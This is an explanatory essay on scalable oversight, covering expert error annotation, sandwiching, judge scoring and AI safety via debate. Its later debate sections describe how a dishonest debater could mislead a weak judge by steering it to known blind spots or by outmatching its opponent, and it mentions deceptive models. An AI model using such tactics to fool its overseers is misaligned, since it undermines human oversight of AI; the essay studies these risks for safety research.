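# Checking whether an AI model's explanation is correct: expert annotation, debate and the evidence for each

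## What it means for an explanation to be correct, and why checking it is expensive

When a language model answers a hard question, it usually also writes an explanation of why its answer is right. The explanation is correct if its steps are true and support the answer. Checking this often takes an expert in the question's field, and there are far fewer expert hours than explanations to check. This problem is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker or less informed overseer can supervise a more capable system. Researchers have tried paying experts to mark errors in model-written arguments, having two models argue against each other in front of a non-expert, having one model criticise another's work, and training models to write explanations that a weaker reader can check.

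The largest example now comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a formal language that lets a small program check every step mechanically. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain issues.

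On 7 October OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The same article puts the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42%. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi points out that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. A month later, Liu (2026) reported in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that his group's checking program had found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu is describing his own group's tool, and a mistake in a manuscript does not necessarily invalidate its theorem. Still, these errors are reason enough not to take the results without a Lean version on trust.

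### Why experts are the bottleneck

Three hours of computation is very little time compared with what a referee needs. Major results in mathematics typically need months or years of expert review before the field accepts them (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős in May 2026, nine mathematicians worked on verifying and explaining the argument. Some readers of the October collection have postponed checking whether the results are correct. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, extracted new lemmas and constructions from 38 of the 372 families and left their validity for later study.

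An earlier, smaller exercise shows more clearly what checking involves. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their own current research under the name First Proof, and OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". According to Liu, experts eventually judged about five of the solutions correct. OpenAI at first thought one attempt was probably correct, but reassessed it after criticism from specialists and the wider community. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) treats this as a warning about proofs that look convincing at first. The errors were often hard to spot. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cite a published theorem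 as if it were stronger than it is, or that make the crucial mistake in the middle of a tedious calculation, where a reader's attention flags.

Explanations are easier to check in mathematics, because the proof assistant Lean can verify formal proofs. But a formal proof certifies only the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that this statement captures the claim in ordinary language. Mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement did so for a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines that OpenAI released in September 2026. A diagnosis or a legal opinion can't be checked in Lean, so a trained person has to read the argument.

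### One answer, two explanations

Suppose a patient arrives at hospital with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The patient's kidneys work and the level of potassium in the blood is normal. The doctors are about to start insulin, and someone asks a model whether they should add potassium to the drip. The model answers yes and explains:

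1. The patient has passed large amounts of urine for days and has lost potassium in it.
2. The blood level still looks normal because potassium has moved out of the cells into the blood.
3. Insulin will move potassium back into the cells.
4. The level in the blood will therefore fall, perhaps far enough to disturb the heart's rhythm.
5. So the doctors should add potassium now and keep measuring it.

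This explanation is correct. If only step 3 were changed, to "Insulin makes the kidneys excrete potassium", the answer "yes" would still be right, but the explanation would rest on a false step. The error matters when someone reuses the reasoning. A reader who believed the new step 3 would conclude that insulin cannot lower potassium in a patient whose kidneys have failed, but doctors give such patients insulin (with glucose) as an emergency treatment to lower their potassium.

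An explanation is convincing if it leads its reader to accept it. To a reader without medical training, the two versions are about equally convincing, and the false one may even read more smoothly because step 1 has already mentioned urine. Convincingness depends on the reader as well as the text, so readers can accept a false explanation, and a true one in unfamiliar terms may persuade nobody.

The false version also shows why it is not enough to count right verdicts. Imagine three people who each have to say whether the explanation is correct or flawed. Anna accepts it. Ben rejects it, on the grounds that a patient who has lost potassium could not have a normal blood level, so step 2 must be wrong. Chloe rejects it because of step 3. Verdict accuracy, the rate at which a checker rightly calls explanations correct or flawed, gives Ben and Chloe the same credit. Flaw identification, the rate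 at which a checker names the same error that the expert marked, gives credit to Chloe alone. Ben was lucky, and on the original explanation his objection would have led him to reject a sound argument. (A test that scored only the final answer, yes or no, would be cruder still: Anna would pass it.)

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that most experiments on oversight have measured the verdict and paid far less attention to whether the judge found the real problem. Their *FindTheFlaws* is a group of five datasets with expert-checked solutions and errors. One of its tests consists of about 300 cases like the false step 3, in which an argument rightly classifies a computer program as correct or incorrect but gets the reasons wrong. The best model named the expert's error in 40% of them, and the human baseline was 26%. The low human figure suggests that skilled programmers don't always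 agree on what the error is, so some of the shortfall may come from the reference answers rather than the checkers.

### Correct and faithful are different properties

An explanation is faithful if it reports the process that produced the answer. A model might have memorised "add potassium" from thousands of exam questions and composed the five steps afterwards, in which case the explanation would be correct but unfaithful. Another model might really have worked from the belief about the kidneys and written it down, which makes its explanation faithful and incorrect. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, came with Lean certificates for ten results and the model's narration of how it had thought about them. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, notes that the model reconstructed these narrations from reasoning traces that OpenAI did not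 publish. Anyone can run a certificate to confirm that the formal proof holds, but this doesn't show that the narration matches the traces, and outsiders cannot compare the two. Someone who cares only about correctness can assess the steps of an argument without knowing anything about the model's internal workings.

### The judge and what the judge lacks

The judge is the person or weaker model that must decide whether an answer or explanation is correct. Judges fall short of experts in two ways. With an information gap, the judge lacks evidence that the models can see, like a physician who has to decide the potassium question without the patient's chart. With a skill gap, the judge has all the evidence but can't evaluate it, like a layperson who has the chart and all five steps but can't tell which version of step 3 is true. The two gaps call for different help, because a quotation from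 the chart may close the information gap but does little for the skill gap.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used one task of each type in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In the first, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a short story of about 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so the time limit created an information gap. The second used questions from MMLU, a benchmark built largely on practice exams, many of which need specialised knowledge. Participants could read the whole question and still not know the answer, so the gap was mostly one of skill.

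Standard ways to help the judge include debate and critics. In a debate, two models argue against each other before the judge. (Some researchers also use the word for a cooperative group discussion among models.) A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's answer or explanation and reports them to the judge. To test whether either method helps, experimenters usually compare it with a baseline called consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge unopposed.

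Consultancy has two versions, and the choice between them can change whether debate appears to help. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter tells the model which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model defends the answer it chose itself. If a model picks the right answer to 80% of the questions and a judge believes whatever it argues, the judge will be right 80% of the time under open consultancy and 50% under assigned consultancy. A debate after which judges are right 70% of the time would therefore look 20 points better than assigned consultancy but 10 points worse than open consultancy. Assigned consultancy better represents a model that may be trying to mislead, while open consultancy is closer to how people use models now.

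### Sandwiching

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer, but scalable oversight is meant for cases where nobody reliable does. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this difficulty in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental design. Researchers pick a task on which a current model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including materials the experts wrote earlier. The experts score the results at the end.

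Cotra gave the example of a group of non-clinicians trying to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many different ways and keep only the answers that the model gives consistently. They could not be sure this had worked, just as no one could be sure with a model more capable than any expert. In the medical example, however, clinicians can grade the attempt before anyone is harmed. If a technique succeeds repeatedly, on the first try and across many tasks, researchers have some reason to rely on it where no expert can grade the results.

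Full sandwiching is expensive, so in the first experiment Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the answer keys of existing multiple-choice tests. They found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. An answer key is cheaper than an expert, but it contains only final answers, so both versions of the potassium explanation would count as right. An expert has to go through the steps to score the explanation itself. Recchia and colleagues say earlier work mostly used binary verdicts because such expert labels are expensive.

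### Scoring a judge

Plain accuracy is a misleading measure when most explanations in a test are correct. If 74 out of 100 explanations are correct, a judge who labels them all "correct" without reading them has an accuracy of 74%.

The usual remedy is the F1 score, which combines two quantities for one class of verdict. For the class "flawed", precision is the share of the judge's "flawed" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the flawed explanations that the judge caught. F1 is their harmonic mean:

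$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the class "correct", the lazy judge has a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.85. For the class "flawed", the judge catches nothing, so the F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.43. A second judge who rejects 26 explanations, 13 of them correctly, also gets 74 out of 100 verdicts right.

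| Judge | Accuracy | F1, "correct" | F1, "flawed" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "correct" | 74% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Catches half the flaws, with 13 false alarms | 74% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The two judges have the same accuracy, and the lazy judge has a higher F1 for the class "correct". Macro-F1 correctly ranks the lazy judge lower.

This detail matters when reading published results because the main scores in *FindTheFlaws* are F1 with "correct" as the positive class. On its set of graduate-level science questions, half of the 382 solutions are correct, so a judge who approved everything would score 0.67. The best model scored 0.80, only 0.13 higher. On the surgery set, where 1,245 of 1,813 sentences are correct, approving everything would score 0.81, and the best model scored 0.94. The same score can therefore mean different things on different datasets. None of these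 measures, including macro-F1, distinguishes Ben from Chloe, because they all count only verdicts.

### Four positions

Researchers disagree about how to use scarce expert time and how much of it other methods can replace. Advocates of annotation want experts to mark the exact errors in a set of explanations, which can then be used to test cheaper methods. Advocates of debate expect that a non-expert judge can find the truth when two capable models are rewarded for exposing each other's mistakes. Others think that a single critic, or a model trained to write explanations that are easy to check, can give the judge enough help without a debate. Sceptics point to the obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many steps that nobody, including an honest opponent, can locate the error, and they doubt that any of these methods can solve this problem.

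## The case for having experts mark the errors

When an oversight experiment counts only correct verdicts, a method that raises the count may have helped judges find the real flaws, or it may have given them objections that sounded good and happened to support the right verdict, like Ben's objection to the potassium explanation. Advocates of annotation hold that nobody can tell which happened unless experts have recorded what is wrong with each explanation. Recchia and colleagues, who set out this position in full, care about the difference mainly because a judge who rejects false arguments for poor reasons may stop rejecting them when the questions get harder.

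If judges in a debate experiment become less accurate as the questions get harder, error labels could help show why. The judges may merely find the debates harder to follow, in which case their mistakes don't reward dishonesty. Or the true side may have lost its advantage, so that debaters on both sides do better with persuasive claims that don't hold up. Only in the second case would training models to win debates teach them to mislead. To tell which is happening, someone has to check whether the flaws that debaters point out are real, and that requires hard questions with known flaws.

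Few such questions existed. According to Recchia and colleagues, the most varied earlier debate experiments covered mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks, but only one of the datasets marked where the errors were, and its problems were synthetic. In the closest earlier dataset, FELM, experts did locate and explain errors, but two thirds of the prompts didn't need an expert. They were things like grade-school sums, requests for recommendations and questions from Quora. Researchers who study whether explanations help people make decisions had a similar shortage. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) reviewed 53 text datasets and recommended four. Many of the others had no real application or were so easy that people didn't need help (one includes a question about what a waiter does at the end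 of a meal).

### Where the flaws came from

Recchia and colleagues filled the gap with five datasets, which they built in quite different ways.

Adversarial MedQA uses medical exam questions selected because models get them wrong. Models wrote out solutions, and clinicians judged each one and described any errors in their own words. The models made these errors while trying to answer the questions; nobody planted them.

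GPQA Diamond Plus starts from 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has a correct step-by-step solution and a flawed one that an expert wrote to look convincing. Modified TheoremQA uses the same format for questions that require applying a theorem, but models wrote both solutions, adding errors on request. People then reviewed the results and sometimes improved or rewrote them. In both datasets, the task is to find the first wrong step.

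Python650 contains two arguments by a model about each of 648 computer programs, one that the program solves its problem and one that it doesn't, so exactly one argument in each pair has the right verdict. Programmers then explained what was wrong with the arguments, including those with the right verdict.

The last dataset, CELS, covers American contract and evidence law, surgery, and Lojban, a constructed language whose grammar is based on formal logic. Each question comes with four model-written solutions of 10 to 13 sentences. Experts judged every sentence separately and wrote critiques.

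| Dataset | Who produced the flaws | What the experts' reference records | Usable solutions | All solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Models, by mistake | Description of the error | 222 | 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Experts, on purpose | First wrong step | 382 | 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Models on request, with human review | First wrong step | 190 | 190 |
| Python650 | Models arguing an assigned side | Description of the error | 1,266 | 1,296 |
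| CELS Law | Models | Verdict and critique per sentence | 40 | 40 |
| CELS Lojban | Models | Verdict and critique per sentence | 120 | 192 |
| CELS Surgery | Models | Verdict and critique per sentence | 212 | 220 |

"Usable" here means the experts confirmed that the question and its answer choices were unambiguous. The counts include both correct and flawed solutions.

Each source of errors has a weakness. Natural mistakes are closest to what users meet today, but researchers can't choose in advance what kind they will get. Researchers know from the start where an inserted error is, but it is somewhat artificial. Recchia and colleagues concede that their errors may differ in kind from those of a deceptive model or a model trained to win debates. The solutions that experts wrote to mislead come closest to deception, but each takes an expert's time and there are fewer than 200.

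The datasets also lean towards errors serious enough to produce a wrong final answer. This makes them easier to pass than they look, because a model that can solve the question could compare its own answer with the given one and say "flawed" without reading the steps. The main safeguards against this are the second half of the test, where the model must identify the error, and the Python arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

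Scoring a free-text description requires another judgement, because two descriptions of one error rarely use the same words. Recchia and colleagues had a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, decide whether the checker's description matched the expert's. Where several annotators had described the error, the test kept only one description, so a checker could find a real error that another annotator had also found and still lose the point.

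### Labelling every step

Researchers at OpenAI had already marked errors on a far larger scale to train models. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Each step in the dataset, PRM800K, has a positive, negative or neutral label, where "neutral" covers steps that are valid but subtly misleading or unproductive. The labelers could see the right final answer but no worked solution. In the main phase they stopped at the first negative step, because one mistake is enough to show that the solution is wrong.

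These labels let people's judgements do more work than the people could have done themselves. Lightman and colleagues trained a model to predict the label of each step and scored a whole solution by multiplying the predictions:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{step } i \text{ is correct})$$

The researchers then used the step-checking model to score many candidate solutions to each problem and picked the one with the highest score. On recent exam questions from outside the training data, the chosen answer was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The training sets for the two models were not comparable, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models on identical data, using the large step-checking model in place of human labelers. Training on step labels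 again produced better results.

So marking errors is useful even for someone who only cares about final answers. But PRM800K is weaker evidence about explanations than its size suggests. To get the most out of each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed people solutions that had reached a wrong answer but that the current model rated highly. Only about 14% of the solutions end in a right answer, so the dataset contains much more about how wrong answers arise than about right answers that rest on a false step. The labelers were also not necessarily domain experts. They had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions.

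Later datasets used harder material and more qualified annotators. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three of the strongest models of the time write proofs for 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, then marked every step of 200 proofs, with the official solutions at hand. Three rounds of review followed. The work covered 1,860 steps and took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per proof.

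Most of the Olympiad problems ask for a proof rather than a number, so a checker can't catch a flawed solution by comparing its final answer with a memorised one, as it can for many of the *FindTheFlaws* questions. The annotators also marked a step as incorrect if it relied on a claim the writer hadn't justified. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but far fewer proofs were, because a single incorrect step makes the whole proof incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

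What counts as a wrong step depends partly on convention. In the false potassium explanation, step 3 says that insulin makes the kidneys excrete potassium, and step 4 concludes that the level in the blood will therefore fall. The level will fall, but for another reason. Lightman and colleagues would have had their labelers stop at step 3. Under the rule of Pandit and colleagues, a step that derives from a mistake is itself a mistake, so step 4 is also wrong. Someone who judged step 4 on its own, as a claim about the patient, would mark it correct. All three conventions are reasonable, but a score for "steps judged correctly" on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, and annotators who haven't agreed on a convention will disagree even if they all know the medicine.

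Step labels also go out of date. An open-source checker that scored 78.3 on finding the first error in ProcessBench, a somewhat older collection of easier problems attempted by weaker models, scored 37.3 on the same task with the Olympiad proofs. Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers fail by marking nearly every step as correct. If errors from stronger models are harder to see, experts will have to mark new solutions for each generation of models, and the reading will take longer each time.

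Researchers can save experts' time by constructing the errors. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 types of clinical error to produce 13,000 chains of medical reasoning with 113,910 step labels, and 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the material. Reviewing a constructed error is less work than searching an argument for unknown mistakes, because the physician starts with a proposal about what is wrong. But as with the inserted errors in TheoremQA, the collection can only contain kinds of error that its builders thought of, and an actual model may make others.

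### Writing the judgement down in advance

Experts can also record their judgement before there is any explanation to mark. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health. For each one, physicians wrote a rubric listing what a good reply should contain or avoid, with points for each item. When a model produces a new reply, another model decides which items the reply satisfies. The same rubric can therefore grade any number of replies without more work from the physicians. Labels on steps can't be reused directly in this way, because they apply to one particular text.

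A rubric for the potassium question might give five points for advising potassium before the insulin starts, three for explaining that insulin moves potassium into the cells, and two for advising repeated measurements. The false explanation would lose the three points for the mechanism but keep the other seven, because the answer and the advice are right. Whoever writes the rubric could add a penalty for the claim about the kidneys, but only after thinking of that mistake. If a model instead wrote that insulin destroys potassium, and no item covered that claim, it would lose the same three points as if it had left out the mechanism.

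Rubrics suit questions where experts can foresee what matters and where answers often leave something out. They are worse at catching a novel false step in an otherwise complete argument. When a model applies the rubric, researchers also have to check that it accepts a correct mechanism described in unfamiliar words and rejects a false one that uses the right vocabulary. To test this, they need experts to grade a sample of replies directly.

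### How reliable are the experts?

Using experts to mark errors requires experts whose marks are reliable enough to serve as the reference, and the medical part of *FindTheFlaws* gives reason to doubt that they are. Recchia and colleagues report that clinicians took a median of 29 minutes per question, so a single reading of all 319 questions would take about 150 hours. Even after half an hour with a question, clinicians agreed with the exam's official answer only 51 to 59% of the time. The project set aside 97 of the 319 questions as unreliable.

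This doesn't mean that clinicians are wrong about medicine half the time, because the questions were ones that models had got wrong. Models make more mistakes on questions that are ambiguous or have an error in the answer key. Anyone who wants to test oversight near the limit of what models can do also has to look for questions that models find hard, and will also find flawed ones among them. The Lojban set lost an even larger share, 72 of 192 solutions, while the theorem questions and the small law set lost none.

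Experts also disagree about individual sentences within an answer. In the surgery set, 479 of 2,383 sentences were ambiguous, about one in five. Recchia and colleagues exclude from their tests any sentence on which no majority of experts agreed, along with eight whole solutions, which leaves 1,813 sentences. This is a sensible precaution, but someone who reads a model's explanation of an operation will meet ambiguous sentences too, and the test doesn't show how a checker handles them.

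The programming arguments provide the best evidence for expert annotation and some of the best evidence against it. Annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that had reached the right verdict, and a check of the verdicts alone would have accepted all 648 as good explanations. But the low human baseline on these flawed arguments suggests that even skilled programmers often disagree on what the error is. When two of them disagree, it is unclear whether a model that gives a third answer has failed.

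Part of the trouble is that an error need not have a single location. If two statements contradict each other, an annotator can blame either. Recchia and colleagues tested this by giving o3, an OpenAI model, the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asking for the first error. Even with this help, o3 agreed with the flawed solution's author about the error's location on only 79% of the science questions and 91% of the theorem questions. By this rough estimate, a checker that scored 79% on the science questions could be as good as anyone can measure with these labels.

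Other projects report better agreement, usually on easier material. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two annotators independently labelled each step that AI agents took when using tools such as search engines, and they agreed on 89.1% of steps. Raw agreement flatters annotators when one label is very common, since two people who always gave that label would agree perfectly. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

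$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that would arise if both annotators assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.767, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%. They judged actions rather than arguments, and they needed an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, so I would not expect the figure to hold for surgeons.

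Even final answers that experts have worked hard on can be wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that professional mathematicians wrote to test models. In June 2026 its publisher, Epoch AI, released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The errors were in the problems and their answers. FrontierMath had no marked explanations, so the figure isn't an error rate for the kind of annotation in *FindTheFlaws*. It is still indirectly relevant, because an expert who marks an explanation relies on the question being sound and usually has the official answer at hand.

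### What can be done about unreliable labels

The usual remedy for annotators' mistakes is to ask more people. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of science and logic problems, three annotators independently marked the first wrong step in each solution and the type of error. Where they disagreed, each saw the others' marks and reasons and could reconsider. The project then discarded the solutions that still had no majority, about 15% of the total. This process surely removes slips. It is less clear how well it works when one annotator sees something the other two missed, because that annotator has to persuade at least one of them.

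How much a majority helps depends on how good its members are. If three annotators independently give the right verdict with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three independent experts are each right with probability $p = 0.8$, their majority vote is right with probability about 0.90, a clear gain. At $p = 0.55$ the figure is 0.57, which hardly justifies paying three people. Real annotators are also not independent. Three surgeons who learned the same outdated rule will outvote a colleague who knows better. Voting therefore works best where experts are already fairly reliable, and helps least with the hard questions that motivate using experts.

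Another option is to keep the disagreement and measure whether it matters. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) tests six methods for finding the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. More than one person labelled 294 of the agent histories. The researchers drew one person's label at random for each history, scored all six methods against those labels, and repeated this 10,000 times. The full ranking changed between draws, but the top method was more stable. Studies of oversight could do the same. If debate beats a single critic whichever expert's marks are used, disagreement among the experts doesn't threaten that conclusion, though it limits how precisely anyone can state the size of the advantage.

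Recchia and colleagues use several annotators for the clinical material and flag unreliable items instead of deleting them, so later researchers can repeat an experiment with and without the doubtful cases. Keeping the flagged items also shows how much time the dataset took, because the clinicians spent half an hour on each of the 97 questions that were set aside as well.

Models can help find experts' mistakes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a project that relabelled ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and examined hard images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the human annotators. In about half of these cases, the annotators accepted that the model's view had merit. In the rest, they kept their own view and the model was wrong. The disagreements were therefore well worth checking, but adopting the model's label automatically would often have been a mistake. Photographs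 are much simpler than arguments, but I see no reason why the same lesson shouldn't apply to explanations.

In some projects, models label the steps before people do. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, two models label every step, and how people review the case depends on whether the models agree. Using models from different companies makes a shared blind spot less likely, but a mistake that both overlook still looks exactly like a step on which they rightly agree. In *AgentProcessBench*, the annotators also had suggestions from models. Their final labels matched those of three reference models on only 67 to 72% of steps, and the paper presents this as a sign that the annotators kept their independence.

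### Debate as a check on the experts

Scale AI, a company that sells training data, has gone furthest in using models to check expert work. The figures that follow are the company's own. Its most advanced data consists of PhD-level problems with answers and reasoning. One expert solves each problem, and a second solves it without seeing the first attempt. The two discuss any disagreement before a final human check, but wrong answers still got through this process.

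Scale AI added a debate among models. Two models solve the problem independently. If they disagree with each other or with the expert's solution, they argue, and a third model decides whether the expert's answer and reasoning are correct. On the company's hardest dataset, a single model caught 23% of the wrong answers and the debate caught 82%. When the company put the system before the last human review, the reviewer flagged 1% of items, down from 9%.

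The gain came with many more false alarms. The share of correct answers that the system wrongly flagged rose by an average of 29 percentage points across the tests. If 90 of 1,000 items were wrong, a single model would catch about 21 of them at these rates and the debate about 74. But the debate would also flag about 264 more correct items, roughly five for every extra error it caught. This calculation mixes figures from different datasets, so it gives only a sense of scale. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged items. A data seller can discard them if enough data remains. If an expert has to recheck every flagged item, that takes up a good part of the expert time the method was supposed to save.

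Scale AI also offered the system's comments to its experts while they were still writing. Only 15% of the experts used them, and 87% of those went on to replace a wrong answer with the right one. That rate is impressive, but the group was self-selected, and experts who already had doubts were perhaps the most likely to take the advice. The result doesn't show what the comments would have done for the other 85%.

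Using debate to clean labels creates a further problem for oversight research, because advocates of annotation want expert labels in order to test whether debate works. If debate has already decided which labels survive, an error that debaters tend to miss stays in the data labelled "correct", and a later debate that misses it again is scored as correct. This is tolerable in a dataset for training models, but a dataset for testing debate needs at least a subset that experts have marked without seeing what any debater said, even if that takes half an hour per medical question or two and a half hours per Olympiad proof.

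## The case for debate before a non-expert judge

Experts can't check every step when a model writes thousands of explanations, so proponents of debate want a judge without expert training to reach the right verdict from a short argument between two models. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their central claim is that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, a judge who could never check a whole explanation can tell which side is wrong by checking the one step that the debaters end up disputing.

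In Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described how he arrived at the idea of debate. If people can't tell whether a model's answer is right, one could train a second model to explain it. People may not understand that explanation either, so one could train a third model to explain it, and so on without end. Then AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, showed how strong a model can become at a two-player game. Irving realised that the series turns into a two-player game if the second model looks for flaws in the answer and the third looks for flaws in the second's objections. A weak judge might be enough for such a game, as in Go, where a novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good but can count the score once two professionals have played to the end.

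### How a debate proceeds

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both models see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true thing.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss.

The dispute narrows during the third step. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply attacks the one before it, so neither debater lists everything that matters about beaches or the weather. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

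The judge has then seen only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument. That line is still evidence about the others, because a strong opponent attacks the weakest point it can find. If Alice's case had a worse flaw than the one Bob raised, he should have raised it instead. A single refuted point is also enough to lose, unlike in competitive debating between people, where a speaker has to answer everything. A model therefore can't protect a false step by adding many true ones.

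Step 5 makes the game zero-sum. In the formal version in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the first debater's reward is the probability that the judge accepts its case, and the second debater's reward is one minus that probability. Rewarding both models when both are honest would require a way to recognise honesty, which is the original problem. Two models with a shared reward could also agree on statements that sound consistent but are false.

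Some experiments use a more graded reward. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges for a probability and gave each debater the base-2 logarithm of the probability on that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 90% for Alice's answer, she scores −0.15 and Bob scores −3.32. Whatever raises one debater's score lowers the other's, though the game isn't strictly zero-sum because the scores don't add up to a constant. The judge's score was the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so judges did best to stop once they were unlikely to learn much from another round.

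Judged debate differs from group discussion, also called debate, in which several models compare answers and revise them until they agree. A model that changes its answer in a discussion may improve the result, but in a judged debate it loses. In the holiday debate, for example, Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii after hearing about Bali. Irving and colleagues admit that people don't normally argue this way, since they learn from each other as they go, but they are interested in the end of training, when both models already open with their best argument. The incentives also differ. If every model in a discussion makes the same mistake, none gains by challenging it, while a model in a judged debate wins by exposing it.

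Judging every debate would take a lot of human time, even if the judges aren't experts. Irving and colleagues propose training another model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, a user could take a debater's first answer and skip the debate. Irving added in 2019 that a user who cares about the reasons could act as judge and explore some of the arguments, which is the use that matters for checking a particular explanation. He also warned that if judging turned out to be as hard as debating, developers would need a trustworthy judge model before they could train trustworthy debaters.

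### One false step among 1,024

Suppose Alice offers an explanation with 1,024 steps, and step 700 is false. Bob knows where the error is. The judge can check any single step but has no time to check them all.

Alice first states what she has established by step 512. Bob must now say which half is wrong. He accepts her interim conclusion and says that the final conclusion doesn't follow from it, so the error lies in steps 513 to 1,024. Alice then states what she has established by step 768, and Bob says that the error comes before that point. The third round leaves steps 641 to 768, and the fourth leaves 641 to 704. After ten rounds only step 700 is left, because

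$$\frac{1024}{2^{10}} = 1$$

The judge checks step 700, finds that it is false and rules for Bob. At five minutes per step, checking the whole explanation would have taken about 85 hours. A longer explanation adds little work, since twenty rounds are enough for just over a million steps. The judge also learns where the flaw is, which puts the judge in Chloe's position rather than Ben's.

The same procedure protects a correct explanation. If all 1,024 steps are true and Bob pretends there is an error, he still has to choose a half in every round. He ends at a true step, the judge finds nothing wrong with it, and Alice wins.

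### What the example takes for granted

This method works mainly because Bob can tell which half of the argument contains the error. If he knew only that there was an error somewhere and guessed a half in each of the ten rounds, he would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching step 700, no better than checking one step at random. If he picks the right half 99% of the time, he reaches the false step in about 90% of debates, but this falls to 35% if he is right only 90% of the time. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that finding the flawed part of an argument may take far more computation than making the argument did. This possibility is why sceptics worry about obfuscated arguments. The debaters must also be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Developers can use the same model for both sides, but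 then neither debater can point out an error that the model can't detect.

A judge who is right about most steps can still decide a debate wrongly, because the outcome depends on the last step. If a judge would wrongly reject 1% of true steps, a correct explanation with 1,024 steps will contain about ten that the judge would reject. A dishonest Bob who knows the judge's weaknesses can steer the debate to one of them. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. They suggest using several judges, selecting or training better ones, and finding out which kinds of question people judge badly.

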